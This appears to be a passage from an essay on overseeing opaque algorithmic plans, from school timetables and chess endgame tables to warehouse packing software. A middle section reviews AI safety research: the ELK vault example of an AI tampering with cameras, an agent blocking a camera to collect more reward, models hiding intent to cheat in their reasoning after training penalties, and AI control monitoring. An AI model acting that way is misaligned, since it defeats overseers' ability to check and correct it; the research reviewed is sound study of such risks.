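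The empty list supports Hill's argument. A human programmer might be unable to explain how she fixed a sorting program, but her employer could safely assume she knew it should return the numbers. A human planner likewise knows that parents have jobs, even if nobody mentions it. A search algorithm has only the formula and data that people give it, so they have more reason to ask what was sacrificed to achieve a high score.

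Still, human judgement didn't prevent the trouble in Boston. People chose the aims, held the meetings and voted for the timetable, even though they all presumably knew that parents have jobs. Hill's argument is a reason to examine an algorithm's output more closely, but officials who approve its plans should also have to explain why.

### Unsuccessful or only unjustified

In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. If she is right, some plans may turn out well for everyone even though nobody can give the people affected an adequate reason for their treatment.

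Suppose Boston had introduced a timetable that left every family better off but refused to say how it had chosen the times. Parents could fairly complain about the refusal, but it would be odd to say that the timetable had failed. "Unjustified" would describe the problem better than "unsuccessful". The same is true of the credit decision in Austria, where the woman was entitled to an explanation whether or not her score was an accurate prediction.

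If a public body should always aim to treat people as entitled to reasons, as some might argue, then an unexplained plan fails in part of its purpose. The district could correct that failure by publishing its reasons, without changing any start times. But reasons alone would not have fixed the actual 2017 timetable, because Seth Davis's daughter would still have needed someone to look after her at 2 o'clock. Nor would an explanation have rescued the Australian debt notices, since an honest one would have shown that many people didn't owe the money.

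## Supervising a plan one cannot follow

Boston's parents had months to study the new school times before they took effect, but someone supervising an automatic system may have only minutes to decide whether an odd action is a fault or a good idea. The computer scientist Donald Michie thought people could not make that decision well unless the system worked in a way they could follow. He based much of his argument on a chess program.

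### Four million positions

When a chess game comes down to a king and queen against a king and rook, the side with the queen can nearly always force a win, by checkmate or by capturing the rook. Strong players used to think this was easy. In 1977 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program in Toronto that played the rook's side, using a table of the best move for each of about four million positions.

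A computer fills in such a table by working backwards, as a smaller game shows. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one or two counters can win at once. A player who faces three will lose, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. A player who faces four or five can win by leaving three. Each result follows from the results for smaller piles, so nobody has to play out a whole game.

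For chess, the computer starts by marking the positions that the queen's side has already won. It then marks every position from which the queen's side can reach a marked position in one move. Next, it marks every position where *every* move by the rook's side leads to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more. The queen's side cannot force a win from any position left unmarked.

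Let W(p) be the number of moves the queen's side needs from position p when it is about to move, and B(q) the number it still needs from position q when the rook's side is about to move. B is zero once the queen's side has won. Otherwise

$$W(p) = 1 + \min_{q} B(q), \qquad B(q) = \max_{p} W(p)$$

where the minimum covers the positions that the queen's side can move to, and the maximum those that the rook's side can move to. The longest win takes 31 moves.

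The table for the counter game can be summarised in one rule, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of three. The chess table doesn't seem to have a rule like that. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, charted how the number of moves to a win varies with the queen's square. The number is usually much lower when the queen gives check, but most of the other numbers look random. For many of them, Jansen saw no explanation shorter than a large part of the search itself.

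### Masters against the table

At Toronto, Ken Thompson invited two International Masters, former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and Canadian champion Lawrence Day, to play the queen's side against his program. According to *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984), every position they faced was a win for their side, but they failed to win even after many attempts. Chess players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the king helps protect the rook from the queen, but the program separated them repeatedly. "It's in the table" was the only answer anyone could give when Berliner and Day wanted to know the program's strategy.

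The grandmaster Walter Browne then took up the challenge. Jansen dates his games to 1977, though other accounts put them later. Browne started from one of the hardest positions, which takes 31 moves to win with perfect play, and had 50 moves and two hours to do it.

The table can be used to measure Browne's mistakes. If a player needs 20 moves to win and still needs 21 after making one, that move has wasted two. In the first game, Browne made 12 mistakes in 45 moves and wasted 23 moves, so even with perfect play from there he would have won only on move 54. He prepared intensively for a week and tried again from virtually the same position, rotated on the board. This time his 12 mistakes wasted 19 moves, and he won on move 50. If he had wasted one more move, he would not have won. Jansen doubts that Browne had improved much and thinks he was perhaps slightly lucky.

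ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes other top players at a tournament in New Jersey who called the win easy and then failed repeatedly against the table. Jansen's analysis of 24 games between masters suggests that they were so confident because their experience came from human opponents, who also make mistakes. The players with the queen wasted an average of 0.72 moves per turn, while their opponents gave away 0.83. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the queen won about as quickly as it would have with perfect play on both sides. Against a perfect defence, the same players would have gained only 0.28 moves per turn and taken nearly four times as long.

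### Too little explanation, and too much

Berliner and Day only had to play against the program, but Michie and Johnston ask what would happen if people had to supervise something like it. Suppose two supervisors are watching a system run a factory, and it does something that seems as wrong to them as separating the king and rook does to a chess player. They want to know whether it has malfunctioned, but if the system works from a table, it can only repeat the instruction.

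In the 1970s, the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of a rolling mill, as van Emden and Vellino recount in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. A hot slab passed through a series of rollers, each of which made it thinner and had to turn faster than the one before. Errors in the speeds could stop the whole line, at great expense. The company was not satisfied with the results, so it told the human operators to supervise the computer and override it if they suspected a malfunction. The operators couldn't make sense of what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working more accurately than they could. After they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they needed to.

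Suppose a supervisor oversees a system that takes 100,000 actions, 100 of them faulty. All the faulty actions look odd to her, but so do a tenth of the sound ones, or 9,990. If she stops every action that looks odd, she will stop about 100 sound actions for every faulty one. If she understood the system's reasons well enough to recognise nine in ten of the odd-looking sound actions as sound, she would stop only about 10 for every faulty one.

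A program that searches ahead, instead of looking moves up, can print its reasons in full, but that doesn't help much either. The printout would include every line of play it considered, which may run to a million positions or a hundred million. Michie and Johnston estimate that people make about 18 mental discriminations a second. At that speed, a supervisor would need more than 15 hours to glance once at each of a million positions, and 64 days for a hundred million. Michie and Johnston point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and print-outs overwhelmed them.

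Michie called the narrow band between these extremes the *human window*, where a program needs no more memory or calculation than a person can manage. Van Emden and Vellino explain that people must be able both to carry out such a program and to understand it. People can follow the instructions in a table, much as they can use a telephone directory, but can't understand them. A program that applies the rules of chess and searches every line is understandable, but the search is more than a person could carry out. A program in the human window might instead sort positions by a few features and give each group a goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, then search only far enough ahead to reach that goal. A supervisor who asked about a move could then learn its purpose.

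### What transparency would cost

Michie and Johnston conclude that "performance must be sacrificed for the sake of transparency." They think society can afford this because computers keep getting cheaper, while human labour does not.

That is a good argument if the sacrifice is computing time, because a readable program that takes ten times as long can run on a faster machine. But a readable program may also produce worse plans, and cheaper computers won't necessarily fix that. Michie thought a range of equally correct programs could balance memory and calculation differently. If one of them lies in the human window, the supervisor loses nothing in quality. Jansen's irregular chart suggests that queen against rook may have no such program, because perfect play may need too many rules for anyone to remember.

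They also make an exception for tasks of low to moderate complexity, where they consider opacity harmless. If a program allocates resources better than a human project director and does what he wants, he has little reason to ask how it works. But they want an "open box" when a problem is so hard that people and machines must solve it together, or when lives or the economy depend on the answer.

Going by the figures above, stopping every odd action is worthwhile only if a fault does more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless stop. That will rarely be true of a delivery round, but it could easily be true of a nuclear power station. The stakes matter more than the type of task. Boston's timetable was a scheduling problem, like a delivery round, but it affected tens of thousands of families.

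Michie and Johnston call the opposing view "technomorphic". On this view, machines and brains are good at different things, so the best method for one will not be the best for the other. The world chess champion can't examine a million positions in his head, but that is no reason to build the same weakness into a computer. Michie and Johnston agree that this approach gets the most out of the machine, but object that it ignores whether people can work with the result.

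Ken Thompson's table supports the technomorphs better than Michie and Johnston allow. Anyone can check an entry without understanding it, because its number must agree with the numbers for the positions one move later. A second, independently written program could check all four million entries. A supervisor alarmed to see the king and rook separate could look up the position and find that every other move lost sooner. Jansen graded the masters' moves in much the same way, without needing a reason for any of them.

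The check works because the rules of chess are complete and the players want only to win or to hold out as long as possible. The computer in a steel mill relies on a model of the mill, which may be wrong. Checking the computer's answer against the same model would not reveal the error, so the mill's supervisor has a much greater need to know the reasons for the plan.

### The diamond in the vault

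Supervising an AI agent can be harder still, because the agent may be able to affect the evidence that people use to check it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system controls the vault's many locks, sensors and other devices. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. A plan might keep thieves out, or it might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look equally good in each case.

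To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is how to train a model to report such information honestly when people can't see it for themselves.

An obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. People train the reporter on simple cases where they know the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues explain why it might not. Training could produce a *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's calculations into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds where the diamond is and reports whether that is inside the vault. But training could equally produce a *human simulator*, which reports what a person would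 believe after watching the video.

Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering clumsily with the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could detect | No | Yes |

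The training cases all resemble the first three rows, so both reporters get full marks. The reporters differ only in the last row, the case people need help with. If the people who label the training cases sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it reproduces those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, such as cameras, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own security system. People could refuse to use systems whose plans they cannot understand, but if such systems work very well, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them anyway.

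This proposal requires less understanding than Michie did, because the owner of the vault doesn't need to know why the plan works or how the tampering happened. A truthful "no" would be enough for her to reject the plan. A solution would let people supervise some plans without understanding them, provided they knew which questions to ask. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later approach, which aims, roughly, to notice when a model predicts a normal picture for an abnormal reason. In the vault example, it tries to tell cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts only that the diamond will appear to stay.

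### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

Another approach is to train agents not to look for incomprehensible plans. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that lead to high total reward. An action at time t gets credit for the reward at that step and for the rewards that follow:

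$$r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If disabling the vault's camera leads to good videos later, the agent can learn to disable it, even if nobody would have approved. MONA removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be:

$$r_t + a_t$$

where a is the overseer's approval. The agent looks only one step ahead, but the overseer can look much further. She may approve of planning or gathering information because she expects it to be useful later. The agent gains nothing from an action whose value only becomes clear afterwards.

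In one experiment, a simulated agent moved boxes around a small grid. The designers wanted it to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. But the agent received a reward for every box it put in the hole. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could put in more than one. With MONA, it put in only one. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick, because moving a box in front of the camera didn't look like a useful step towards the goal.

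The MONA agent scored fewer points by the formula, which was no loss in this experiment because the designers didn't want the extra boxes. In other cases, a lower score would be a loss. If Berliner had trained a chess program this way, he would presumably have marked it down for separating the king and rook. The program would have learned to play moves that made sense to him, and would have lost sooner than the table did.

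Overseers could reduce this drawback by studying which surprising actions turn out well and approving them in future. But if they approved actions simply because the results looked good, later outcomes would influence the training again, and so could tampering with the camera. They would need to work out why an action had helped before rewarding it.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many current AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This seems to offer much of what Michie wanted, because an overseer can read why an agent is about to do something and stop it in time.

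An agent's written reasoning is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect what matters, such as an intention to cheat. It is *faithful* if it accurately reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, an agent might write that it will change a test so that its faulty code passes, which is all an overseer needs to know, but give a false account of how it found the fault. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats them as properties that researchers have to establish separately.

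In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning faithfully reflects how they reach their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, an overseer reading the reasoning would have seen a plausible argument that left out what had changed the answer.

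*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reviews evidence that models often settle on an answer early and that the rest of their written reasoning is partly for show. One study it covers found that reasoning influences the answer less and less after about 70 to 85 per cent of its length. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines individual steps and also concludes that written reasoning is an imperfect means of oversight. More encouragingly, *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely, regardless of their post-training.

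Task difficulty also matters. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues argue that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing when it can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate steps. This helps overseers, since they most need to read the reasoning behind complicated plans.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less useful, however. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught more cheating when it read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the second model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning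 often no longer revealed the intention.

Rewarding only results is also risky, because such training does nothing to keep the reasoning legible. Michie and Johnston worried in 1984 that economic pressure would favour machines that performed efficiently but were impossible to understand, and training this way could produce such machines.

Other kinds of training may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitorability as something developers can train for directly. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tries to make the information that determines an answer pass through the written reasoning, so that the model can't go straight from the question to the answer. This differs from punishing a model for admitting that it cheats, because it makes the answer depend on the written reasoning. Goodhart's law applies to measures of honesty too, so developers would still have to check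 that a model had not learned to satisfy the new measure in some unexpected way.

Even completely faithful reasoning may not make a plan understandable. A full record of a search through a million positions would be faithful, but no supervisor could use it.

### Checking without following

Overseers can often check a result instead of the reasoning behind it. Within eight months in 1979 and 1980, American forces received three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack. The first came from a tape meant for an exercise, the second from the failure of a single chip, and the third apparently from an attempt to reproduce the second. Michie and Johnston conclude that an officer must be able to get a warning system's reasons for an alert. But an officer can also check the radars and satellites directly, and if they show no missiles, she doesn't need the computer's reasons. Similarly, the owner of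 the vault can open it and have a jeweller examine the diamond.

Such checks work if the evidence is independent of the system and arrives in time. Opening the vault the day after a theft won't bring back the diamond, and most plans affect far more than one object in one room.

Overseers can also get help from other AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in *AI Control* (2023), where GPT-4 wrote programs that might contain deliberate flaws. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that the researchers were willing to trust, looked for suspicious programs, and people had time to examine only a few. If an agent proposes 1,000 plans, one of which is dangerous, people who study ten at random have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. If they instead study the ten that an AI reviewer rates most suspicious, and the dangerous plan is among those ten half the time, their chance is 50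 per cent. The reviewer doesn't have to explain any of the plans to provide this help.

But a weak reviewer may miss the same faults that people miss, and a stronger one may need supervision too. Two copies of the same model could also make the same mistake. Reviewers are therefore most useful when people can test them on plans with known faults, and when the reviewers rely on different evidence from the system they review.

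Refusing every plan that nobody can follow avoids these problems but gives up good plans too. Jansen estimates that the masters who played the rook's side would have held out only about half as long as possible against perfect play. A supervisor of similar skill who kept replacing the table's moves with ones that looked more sensible would therefore have lost about twice as fast.

The consequences could be much more serious outside chess. Michie and Johnston mention a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain that could save lives but could not explain its answers. Doctors did not trust it and kept using it only because their superiors pressed them to. Michie and Johnston took this as a reason to build programs that can explain their answers. But until someone built one, any doctor who ignored a correct diagnosis because it came without an explanation was putting a patient at risk.

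## Plans that people have to carry out

A packer or a driver can read an instruction and do something else, but a plan's score is usually calculated as if they will follow it. In its documents, Amazon projected that a tool for moving warehouse workers to where they were most needed would save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, managers have been bypassing the tool. The projected savings are unlikely in a warehouse where nobody uses it.

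McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, observe that designers often focus on predicting outcomes and don't model how their recommendations will affect people's decisions. This can lead them to choose the wrong plan.

### When the larger box is cheaper

Suppose a program tells packers which box to use and minimises the cost of the boxes. One order fits into a small box, which costs 20 cents, if the packer arranges the items in exactly the right way. It fits easily into a large box, which costs 24 cents. Packing either box takes a minute, and a minute of wages costs 12 cents. But some packers try the small box, give up and move everything into a large one, which takes them another 40 seconds. In cents, and with invented figures:

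| What the packer does | Box | Wages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the small box as instructed | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Tries the small box, then switches | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Uses the large box from the start | 24 | 12 | 36 |

The small box has the better score. If half the packers give up on it, though, the order costs 38 cents on average, and the firm would do better to prescribe the large box. In general, if a share p of operators depart from a plan, its average result is

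$$(1-p)\,F + p\,D$$

where F is the result when people follow the plan and D the result when they don't. For the small box that comes to 32 + 12p cents, so the large box is cheaper whenever more than a third of packers would switch.

The firm could also try to get more packers to use the small box. If an explanation cut switching from a half to a fifth, the average cost would fall to 34.4 cents and the small box would again be the better choice. So it matters whether explanations make people more likely to follow a plan. It also matters whether departing from it makes things worse, since a packer who takes a larger box because the teapot came with padding that isn't in the database has improved on the plan.

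Plans with several steps can also go wrong when people follow only some of the steps. A driver who takes only two of the three turns in a shortcut may end up further from the hotel than one who stayed on the main road. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, by Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet, addresses this problem with a method that starts from what people typically do and looks for plans that lose little when people fall back on their habits, according to a summary in the journal Management Science's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

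### Packers at Alibaba

In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) studied packers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The packers received instructions from software on which items to put in which box and in what order. The software was designed to fill the boxes as fully as possible. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. These departures slowed packing and used more material.

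The researchers distinguish two kinds of departure. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something that the algorithm doesn't, and so finds a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the packer dislikes the prescribed arrangement, can't manage it or chooses not to follow it exactly.

They then built an algorithm that used machine learning to predict which orders, like the one in the example, would lead too many packers to give up on the small box. The algorithm changed the instructions for those orders in advance, assigning them a larger box (Miller, 2020, *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*).

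The trial ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports results only for the "targeted" packages, those for which the new algorithm predicted that packers would switch to a larger box. Packers switched for 29.5 per cent of these packages with the old instructions and 23.8 per cent with the new ones. Average packing time for the targeted packages fell by 4.5 per cent.

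Some fall in switching was to be expected, since a packer who already has a larger box has less reason to fetch one. The shorter packing time is better evidence that the change helped. But the 4.5 per cent saving does not apply to the whole warehouse. The departure rate of 5.8 per cent covers all packages, and if it also held during the trial, targeted packages can have made up at most about a fifth of the total. The overall saving must therefore have been much smaller than 4.5 per cent, though by Miller's account it could still be worth more than $2.6 million a year to Alibaba after paying for larger boxes.

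The designers learned more about the packers, and the work went faster even though nobody explained the algorithm to the packers. So a firm can get better results from a plan without helping the people who carry it out to understand it.

No group of packers in the trial received an explanation, so we don't know whether one would have worked as well or better. We also don't know whether the packers departed from their instructions because they didn't understand the reasons for them. A packer may know that Alibaba wants small boxes to save cardboard and still be unable to fit three jars and an umbrella into one. In that case, she needs an instruction she can follow rather than an explanation.

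Predicting departures from the plan can also leave errors in the data uncorrected. If the database gives the wrong size for a teapot, packers will keep reaching for a larger box, and the algorithm will learn to give them one. But the wrong size will still be in the database, where it can mislead the people who plan how to load the lorries. A supervisor who asked the packers why they kept switching boxes would find the mistake.

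### A formula that anyone could read

Another field experiment did vary how much of the algorithm operators could see. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The experiment took place at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Employees there called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store.

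For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine-learning model that was much harder to interpret. The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often, and did better with them. Brown adds in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the formula led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

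The researchers interviewed ten allocators, two managers and two developers to find out why. They call one explanation *overconfident troubleshooting*. Suppose a store sold 10, 12 and 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the formula gives those weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It predicts sales of 15.6, so it recommends sending 16 bags. An allocator sees that the last week pushed the figure up, decides that a tour group must have come through, and sends 12. She could be right, but nothing in the formula is evidence of a tour group. Allocators at Tapestry often made up such stories to connect the formula's inputs with its output, and then overruled its recommendation.

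The allocators understood how the computer arrived at 16, and they seem to have mistaken this for knowing why a store will sell 16 bags. They were a little like the people who felt sure they knew how a helicopter gets its lift.

The researchers call their other explanation *social proofing*. Respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, so allocators who felt unsure could rely on the judgement of people who knew the job. Liu and colleagues, in a study in the special issue, found similar behaviour among drivers for a ride-sharing company. The drivers were less likely to follow an algorithm's advice on where to go when other drivers were doing something different, or when the advice conflicted with their own experience.

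People's beliefs about who or what made a plan can also affect how hard they work. In a different experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, researchers led workers to believe that an algorithm had set their workload, and productivity rose by an average of 17.9 per cent, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The workers did not need to understand the algorithm. They apparently thought it shared out the work more fairly than a person would.

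The Tapestry experiment can't isolate the effect of being able to read the formula, because the models also differed in other ways. The opaque model used 16 weeks of sales instead of three and took account of promotions and holidays, and colleagues had helped to build it. An allocator who knows that the readable formula ignores holidays has a good reason to overrule it in December, and that reason doesn't apply to the opaque model. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of peer involvement and a model that nobody could scrutinise.

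### Advice that seems too simple

In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) come closer to isolating it with a laboratory experiment. They gave everyone the same advice and varied only what people learned about where it came from.

For each of ten products, the 509 participants, recruited online, saw a chart of past demand and forecast the next figure. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. One group learned only that an algorithm had produced the advice. Another learned that the algorithm averaged the last ten periods. A third received an explanation of a neural network, with the calculations needed to reproduce its forecast. The researchers designed both algorithms to give identical numbers.

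They measured how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{initial forecast}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial forecast}}$$

Someone who starts at 900, sees advice of 1,000 and settles on 950 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent.

| What participants learned | How well they said they understood it (1 to 7) | Weight on advice | Average error in units |
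|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it was an algorithm | 3.65 | 49.3% | 111.2 |
| It takes an average | 6.36 | 36.5% | 135.0 |
| It is a neural network | 4.64 | 55.6% | 106.8 |

The people who understood the algorithm best used it least and made the worst forecasts. Copying the advice would have given an average error of 66.2. The neural network group made slightly smaller errors than the group with no explanation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

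People's opinion of the method seems to explain much of this. Those who thought the algorithm too simple for the task gave its advice less weight, but thinking it too complex made no significant difference. Yet the average was the best possible forecast, because the researchers had generated each product's demand at random around a fixed level. In an earlier experiment, which Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues describe in *Keep It Mystic?*, explaining a simple but optimal algorithm also made people understand it better and use it less.

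The same team gave a class of students a planning problem in which they had to choose which spare parts to stock within a weight limit. An algorithm recommended a selection by taking the parts with the most value per kilogram until no more would fit. About 95 per cent of the class had wanted to know how such algorithms work. But students who received an explanation followed the advice less often than those who didn't, even though every recommended selection was optimal.

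Their doubts were reasonable. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, one part is worth $60 and weighs 6 kg, and two others are worth $45 and weigh 5 kg each. The rule takes the $60 part first, because it has the most value per kilogram, and then has no room for the other two, which together are worth $90. The rule happened to find the optimum in every problem the students faced, but a student who knew only the rule couldn't have known that. A certificate that no other selection was worth more would have been a much better reason to follow the advice than an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

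Explanations can reduce people's use of advice, but sometimes they seem to have very little effect. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people received an AI system's recommendation for investing a pension, and adding a rationale made no detectable difference to how closely they followed it.

One kind of explanation did help at the clothing chain Zara. IESE Business School reports that most managers were more likely to override a pricing tool when it gave them too many recommendations to check. The company then redesigned its dashboards to give managers feedback on their revenue that was easier to interpret, and those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. The feedback helped managers understand the results of their own decisions, which may be more useful than understanding the tool's formula to someone deciding whether to trust it.

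### Skipping the step that looks wrong

An explanation may be most useful when a plan contains a step that looks like a mistake. If the chess masters had been given the table's moves as advice, they would never have followed the ones that separated the king and rook. Participants in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) faced a simpler version of this problem. They played sellers in a small market, and an algorithm recommended prices to them. It normally recommended a high price of 4. To punish departures from that price, it recommended 1 until both sellers had charged 1 in the same round.

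Participants followed the recommendation to charge 4 between 50 and 79 per cent of the time. When the algorithm recommended 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 per cent of cases, presumably because charging so little looked like a waste of money. Their refusals prolonged the punishment, which the algorithm recommended for an average of 1.91 rounds when one would have been enough. The paper concludes that people accepted the algorithm in principle but rejected its advice when following it seemed costly.

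A seller who understood the reason for the low price might have accepted one bad round. But the plan was meant to keep prices high at customers' expense, and the paper found that sellers' departures from it made the market more competitive. Whether operators should follow a plan therefore depends on whose interests it serves.

### When operators know better

In Haubitz and colleagues' experiment, participants had no information that the algorithm lacked, so departing from its advice could help them only by luck. Real operators often do have such information. In another study from the special issue, Kesavan and colleagues ran a large field experiment at an American car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the stock-ordering algorithm raised profits by an average of 4.92 per cent. Their adjustments were especially valuable for products with little sales history, where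 the algorithm had less data to use.

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which analysts received lists of cases either from their managers or from an algorithm. The share of cases that analysts completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists, presumably because the managers knew which cases suited which analysts. Suggesting a completion date, with no explanation, raised the share by about 4 points.

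But operators can also be confident and wrong. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* finds that *censorship bias* leads people to reduce orders just after a stockout, when they have most reason not to. The bias comes from relying on sales records, which leave out customers who found an empty shelf. Suppose a shop stocks eight pots of a yoghurt and sells them all by Wednesday, but could have sold fourteen. An employee who sees recorded sales of eight may cut the system's next order and cause another shortage. A one-sentence explanation of why the system is ordering more yoghurt might well help here.

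Some people are also much better than others at departing from advice. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 90 per cent of the bail judges in one setting did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Banning overrides would prevent many bad decisions, but also some unusually good ones.

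So operators need some way to tell when their own knowledge should count. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to combine their own estimate with an algorithm's in much the same proportions whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable information and not closely enough when they don't. Telling people which inputs the algorithm uses reduced the problem.

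For the van's drivers, that would mean a short list of what the routing program takes into account. If the list includes rush-hour traffic but not street markets, a driver knows that Saturday's market is a reason to change the route and that ordinary traffic isn't. Such a list wouldn't prevent overconfidence, since the allocators at Tapestry knew just as clearly what went into their formula and still invented tour groups. But it would at least help a careful person see where the plan might be wrong.

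Operators can sometimes learn more than this without following the whole computation. Bastani and colleagues used an algorithm to compare what people did in a multi-step task with the best strategy, and turned the most important differences into short tips. In experiments with more than 2,300 participants, people combined the tips with their own experience and worked out further strategies that the tips hadn't mentioned, which a packer can't do if she doesn't know her box has been changed.

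### Managers who would not use the models

Long before anyone worried about machine learning, operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, were arguing about whether people must understand a plan for it to succeed. In 1965, Churchman and Schainblatt compared four positions, which differ on whether the manager has to understand the researcher and whether the researcher has to understand the manager.

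| | Researcher need not understand manager | Researcher must understand manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager need not understand researcher** | Separate functions | Persuasion |
| **Manager must understand researcher** | Communication | Mutual understanding |

Alibaba's new algorithm counts as persuasion, although it adjusted the instructions instead of trying to persuade anyone. Tapestry's readable formula was closer to communication, because allocators could see how it worked but it did not account for how they would react.

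Attempts to persuade people to follow a plan can become misleading. Garcia and colleagues studied hotel managers who received price recommendations but often left prices unchanged because changing them took effort. The algorithm's recommendations were exaggerated to get the managers to act. A manager who assumed the recommended price was the best one would have been wrong, and one who knew about the exaggeration would have had to guess how much to correct for it. Giving the algorithm full control of prices worked considerably better, even though the managers had useful information of their own.

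San Francisco's school district tried something closer to mutual understanding. Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had worked on Boston's rejected timetable, helped to build a tool that let officials explore thousands of nearly optimal school schedules and work out what they wanted as they went. The district adopted a new schedule that saves $5 million a year, and the special issue reports that stakeholders were more satisfied. The tool may not account for all of this success, since the two cities and their schools differ. But officials who can see the trade-offs in moving a school back by half an hour are much better placed to defend the schedule, or to notice that parents will hate it.

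John Little, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a more practical answer in 1970. In *Models and Managers*, he complained that managers hardly ever used the models that researchers built for them. He thought a usable model should be:

- simple enough to understand
- robust, so that a user can't easily get absurd answers from it
- easy to control, so that the user knows how to make it behave as she wants
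- adaptive, so that she can update it as new information comes in
- complete on the important issues, including ones that depend on judgement
- easy to communicate with, so that she can change an input and quickly see the result

Several items on this list concern what a manager can do with a model, and don't require her to follow its calculations. If a dispatcher can close a road on the screen and see the new route, the model is easy to communicate with, even if he doesn't understand the search behind it. Two of the items can also conflict, because a model that covers everything important may no longer be simple. Tapestry's three-week average, for example, was very simple but left out the holidays.

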